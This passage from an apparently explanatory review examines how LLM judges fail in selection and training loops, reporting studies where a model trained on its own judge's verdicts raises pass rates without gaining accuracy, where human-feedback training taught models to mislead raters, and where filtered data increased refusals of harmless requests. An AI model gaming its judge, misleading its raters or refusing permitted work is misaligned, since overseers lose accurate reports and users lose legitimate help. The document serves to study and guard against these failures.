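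$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}\; m_n = 3.2\, m_n$$

| Versions | Winner's score above the mean | True quality above the mean | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |

A larger search finds better prompts. The best of 1,000 prompts is actually about 4 points better than the best of 4, but its score is 11 points higher, so most of the apparent gain is error, even though the judge hasn't changed.

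The example is also too optimistic because the judge's errors are bell-shaped and unrelated to quality, which means a larger search always finds a better prompt. In practice, the few candidates with extreme scores may exploit a flaw in the judge, and then quality can stall or fall as scores rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) describes this problem in reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Other researchers later found that combining several reward models reduces the problem without removing it, and recent studies have looked for it in language-model judges.

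One of these studies, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), includes a real version of the table. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged them without running them. With one program per problem, the judge passed about 47% of the programs, while 27% of all the programs passed hidden tests. When the judge picked the program it judged best out of each 16, it passed about 88% of its picks, but only 29% of those picks passed the tests. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while quality hardly changed.

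### How judges age

Candidates change through selection, but also because the models that produce them improve and their mistakes become harder to spot. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, tested how this affects judges trained for the job. They trained three models, each by three methods, to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a difficult maths problem. Both answers in a pair came from the same model. One version of each judge learned from answers by older, weaker models that solved 17–26% of the problems, and another from answers by newer, stronger ones that solved 42–50%. A judge scored a point only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

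All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This was probably because the newer pairs were harder, rather than because the judges had aged. Before any training, the three models were already 3.5 points less accurate on the newer pairs on average, almost the same as the trained judges' drop of 3.6.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs gives better evidence. On the newer answers, judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by 4.1 on average. With about 2,500 test pairs, only the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. On the older answers, the judges trained on newer answers were 1.1 points worse on average, though they were better in three of the nine cases. The newer training data therefore helped mainly with newer answers, as one would expect if judges become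 less accurate on answers newer than their training data.

Singh and colleagues also tried an update that takes less compute. They gave the old judges from one of the training methods an extra round of training on newer answers. The table shows accuracy on newer answers to questions the judges had not seen in training.

| Judge built on | Old judge | Old judge with continued training | Judge retrained from scratch |
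|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

They conclude that the advantage of retraining from scratch largely disappears, but their accuracy figures don't support this. Continued training gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points over the old judge, while retraining gained 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. The near-zero values in their chart appear to be the continued judge's gain over the old judge, not the retrained judge's lead over the continued one. A second setting, which let the judge move further from its starting point, helped the Llama judge a little more but left the other two worse than before. The comparison is somewhat unfair to continued training, which made one pass over the new answers while retraining made three.

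In 17 of 18 comparisons, even freshly trained judges did worse on unseen questions than on new answers to questions from their training, by as much as 10 points. When a team adds new tasks to its pool, the judge's old accuracy may therefore not apply to them.

The later conference version, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026), adds multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. On these questions, judges trained on older answers lost at most 1.8 points on newer ones, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points, so how quickly judges age seems to depend on the subject. Neither version tests a general model prompted to act as a judge. Such a judge has no training set of old answers to go out of date, though newer mistakes may still be harder for it to catch.

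### Updating the prompt as cases arrive

A team that uses a prompted general model as its judge can update the prompt instead of retraining the model. Kleinkop and colleagues, who call this situation "judge drift", built PromptOps to update the prompt repeatedly. The software stores the judge's score for each case next to a human score. Three separate components determine when to update, which method to use, and which stored cases to learn from. In the simplest method, a stronger model reads some of those cases and writes 12 new rubrics, six from scratch and six by revising the current one. The software tests all 12 and the current rubric on the same cases and keeps the best.

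They tested this on streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a Gemma 4 model. Updates came after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After item 214, they abruptly changed the mix of human scores. The table shows one version of the rubric method with the GPT judge, on streams where low scores came first. Error is the average distance from the human score.

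| Items | Stage | Error | Compared with a judge that was never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164–214 | Before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| 215–265 | After the change, before the next update | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| 266–417 | After one more update | 0.69 | 11% lower |
| 418–500 | After two more updates | 0.52 | 25% lower |

The last two columns imply that the error of the fixed judge, which kept the original prompt, fell from roughly 0.9 before the cases changed to 0.6 just after. In these streams, only the updated judge got worse at the change, probably because its rubric had become too specialised in low-scoring conversations. Updating still lowered the error by 28% across the whole stream.

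Across all three kinds of stream, all 12 combinations of judge and update method had a smaller advantage over the original prompt after the candidates changed. By the end, all 12 were ahead of it again, though most by less than before the change. No method was best for both judges.

The timing of updates also mattered. When the software updated the rubric as soon as the average error on the last 20 cases reached 0.4, the error over the whole stream was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. This required more updates and an immediate human score for every case, and a real team with all those scores wouldn't need the judge. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback would be later, sparser and noisier.

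### When a model learns from the judge

When a model trains on a judge's verdicts, the judge itself causes the candidates to change, unlike in PromptOps, where the cases changed for unrelated reasons. In his main experiment, Zhou had a Qwen model answer grade-school maths problems, judge its own answers, and train to prefer those it had accepted. He measured true accuracy with an answer key that neither the model nor the judge saw. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between pass rate and accuracy didn't grow, so the judge's reward had caused it to grow in the main experiment.

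Judges from other model families also accepted many of the new wrong answers. The share they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Requiring a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge to all accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs.

The experiment exaggerates the danger for most tasks, because Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length to keep its accuracy low. If $a$ is the true accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $r$ the share of right answers that it rejects, the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

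$$(1-a)\,f - a\,r \;\le\; 1-a$$

The gap can reach 80 points when a model's accuracy is 20%, but no more than 16 when it is 84%. When the model could reason normally and reached 84% accuracy, the gap was only 9 points. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that a model mostly fails, which are often the ones developers most want to improve. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the effect appeared in only three of five runs.

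A judge can also fail to protect quality when no model is trained on its scores. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a Gemini model convert pictures of tables into web code and revise each result seven times, using a judge's score and list of errors. A program scored every version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference table. The results table shows the average change in the program's score from the first version under different ways of choosing among the eight versions.

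| Version chosen | 476 financial tables | 272 tables from mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's favourite | −0.006 to −0.018 | +0.005 to +0.007 |
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Best by the reference | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Ties were frequent, and the ranges depend on how the software breaks them. Both sets contained better versions, but the judge missed them on the financial tables, where keeping the first version would have been better than using the judge's choice. On the other set, the judge recovered little of the possible gain.

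Kim also checked whether bad advice from the judge had caused the decline. The financial tables got worse by about the same amount without the judge's list of errors, so most of the damage came from asking for revisions at all, and the judge failed to reject them. Part of the measured loss also comes from a difference in convention. The judge flagged section labels in ordinary cells, and the model merged those cells into wide headers, which the reference tables don't use. Readers might not mind, but the judge was applying its own standard instead of the intended one.

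Requiring a clear improvement before accepting a revision did not help consistently. On the mixed documents, accepting a revision only if the judge scored it at least 20 points higher on a 100-point scale raised the average by 0.012, though Kim chose that margin after seeing the results. On the financial tables, no margin improved on the first version, and no revision met a margin of 60 or more.

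Filters on training data can change the next generation of candidates in ways that a quality score doesn't show. When Zeng and colleagues kept 10% of their pool, selecting by quality or by the model's own prediction error gave similar task scores (71.6 and 70.8). But the model trained on the "quality" examples refused more requests than the other model, both harmful (85% compared with 77%) and harmless (14% compared with 11%). Both models wrote answers about 10% longer than a model trained on a random selection. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the quality filter's selection as in the full pool, and refusals were 1.47 times as common.

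If that model writes the next batch, the judge will receive longer answers and more refusals than it did in validation. Zeng and colleagues ran only one round, so they don't show whether the shift grows. They also tested a selector that lowers a set's value when its mix of traits departs from the pool's. It scored 71.4 on the tasks, almost as high as the quality filter, and reduced their overall measure of behavioural change from 0.36 to 0.13. The method helps only with traits the team measured, and it preserves the pool's mix even if that mix is undesirable.

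A judge's random errors may do less harm in training than its consistent ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a judge tends to wrongly reject a recognisable kind of answer, the trained model follows that tendency more consistently than the judge does.

It is less clear how stable such effects are. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studied an agent that chose among 11 prompting strategies and gave more weight to those a judge preferred. Liu measured how much training on one kind of task affected the agent's later choices on another, where 0 means no effect and 0.5 or more is substantial. The average ranged from 0 to 1.18 across eight combinations of judge and set-up. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average was 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but all eight runs in June gave exactly 0.

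Liu attributes the reversal to a silent update of GPT-4o. But on 27 June, Liu used the same dated version through a different reseller, and the strong effect returned, averaging 1.25 over five runs. A fault at the first reseller or in the software could explain the exact zeros just as well, so the reversal is weak evidence that the judge changed. It is still a good reason to repeat such an experiment before relying on it. The study also measures only which strategies the agent came to prefer, not whether its work got better or worse.

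### A second judge that takes no part in selection

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends against using the judge that drives the updates to score the final results as well. It suggests using a more capable model or a different rubric for the final scoring. This should expose errors specific to the first judge, such as a preference for its own style.

Adding a second judge doesn't expose errors that both judges make. Zhou trained a model to satisfy Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges at once, then checked its answers with a larger Qwen judge not used in training. The share of wrong answers that this judge accepted rose from 56% to 85%. A team relying on this judge would have mistaken the rising pass rate for progress. A judge less similar to the three used in training might have done better, but the results with other families aren't very encouraging.

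Zhou got much better results on the maths problems with a different check, in which the judge wrote down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. The judge then accepted about 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was simply told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain. However, the judge needs to be able to solve the problem. On the programming tasks, this change reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The method also needs answers that software can compare, so it wouldn't work for an essay.

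When an answer key or a set of tests exists, the team should keep part of it out of selection and use that part to check the winners. The held-out part stops being an independent check if the team uses its results to choose between candidates, for example by picking whichever version does best on it each round.

### Fresh human labels

For open-ended work, human scores from the current round are the most direct check on the judge. They have to include candidates the judge selected, since that is where the judge's scores are too high.

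A large failure can be detected with few labels. After Zhou's training, only about 21% of the answers the judge accepted were right, so a person checking 20 of them would have found about four correct ones. If the share of accepted candidates that deserve to pass falls more moderately, from 90% to 80%, a team needs about 200 labels from each of the two rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. At the price Williams and colleagues paid for ratings of medical answers, the 200 labels for one round would cost about $1,800.

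People can be fooled too. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people rating them. So reviewers who can run the code or look up the facts are more useful than reviewers who only read the answer. Of these studies, only PromptOps compares a loop that receives fresh labels in every round with one that doesn't, and its feedback is unrealistically complete.

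### Scheduled updates and limits on rounds

The evidence for updating the judge is mixed. Retraining on new answers improved Singh's judges modestly, and continued training barely improved two of the three. PromptOps lowered the error over time but made some judges worse just after the cases changed. In Wahi's six rounds of calibrating a judge, changing the rubric's content brought no progress, and the only gain came from fixing the order of the judge's output. A regular schedule is therefore a good way to make sure someone checks the judge, but the team should replace it only if the new version does better on fresh labels. Those labels should cover earlier kinds of work too, so that the new version doesn't become too specialised.

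Limiting the number of selection rounds has some support in theory. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a gate can accept a series of updates that each raise the score but lower true performance. Suppose the gate counts only the problems that a program solves within a time limit. The first version solves 20 problems, all too slowly to count. Each update solves one new problem within the limit but can no longer solve two of the original ones. The gate correctly applies its rule and accepts ten updates, which raise the score from 0 to 10, but the program now solves 10 problems instead of 20. The paper suggests occasionally running an evaluation that uses more resources, which in this example means allowing more time.

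The proof shows only that such a decline is possible, and the experiments suggest that a cap on rounds may take effect too late. In Zhou's main experiment, one update was apparently enough to produce the large gap. In Kim's financial tables, 44% of the total decline came with the first revision. A cap would prevent later damage, but the team would still need to check the first round. There is more direct support for limiting the number of candidates in each round, because the gap in Zhou's programming test grew with that number. But a smaller search misses some real improvements, so it may be better to search widely and check the few finalists independently.

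### Comparable or up to date

Keeping the same judge lets a team compare December's candidates with June's, but the judge may become less accurate as the candidates change. Updating it may fix this, but the new scores can't be compared directly with June's, which is also the drawback of an evolving rubric. No update schedule avoids this tradeoff.

A team can ease the conflict by using two judges. An up-to-date judge, which has passed the tests for a replacement judge, selects within each round and scores both the new candidates and the version in use. The old judge scores a sample from every round, but only to continue the historical record. If both judges score the new version higher, that is somewhat reassuring, though they may share an error. If their rankings differ, people should score both versions.

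Comparing each new version only with the last one isn't enough, because the judge's standard can change between comparisons. Suppose one judge prefers detailed answers, so the team replaces version A with version B. The next judge prefers short answers, so the team replaces B with C. Each decision follows the standard of its time, yet C may be no better than A, or even worse. The team should keep a few old versions that it can still run, and occasionally have the current judge and some people compare them with the newest one on both old and new tasks. Singh's results suggest that a current judge can do this reasonably well, since judges trained on newer answers lost only about a point on older ones.
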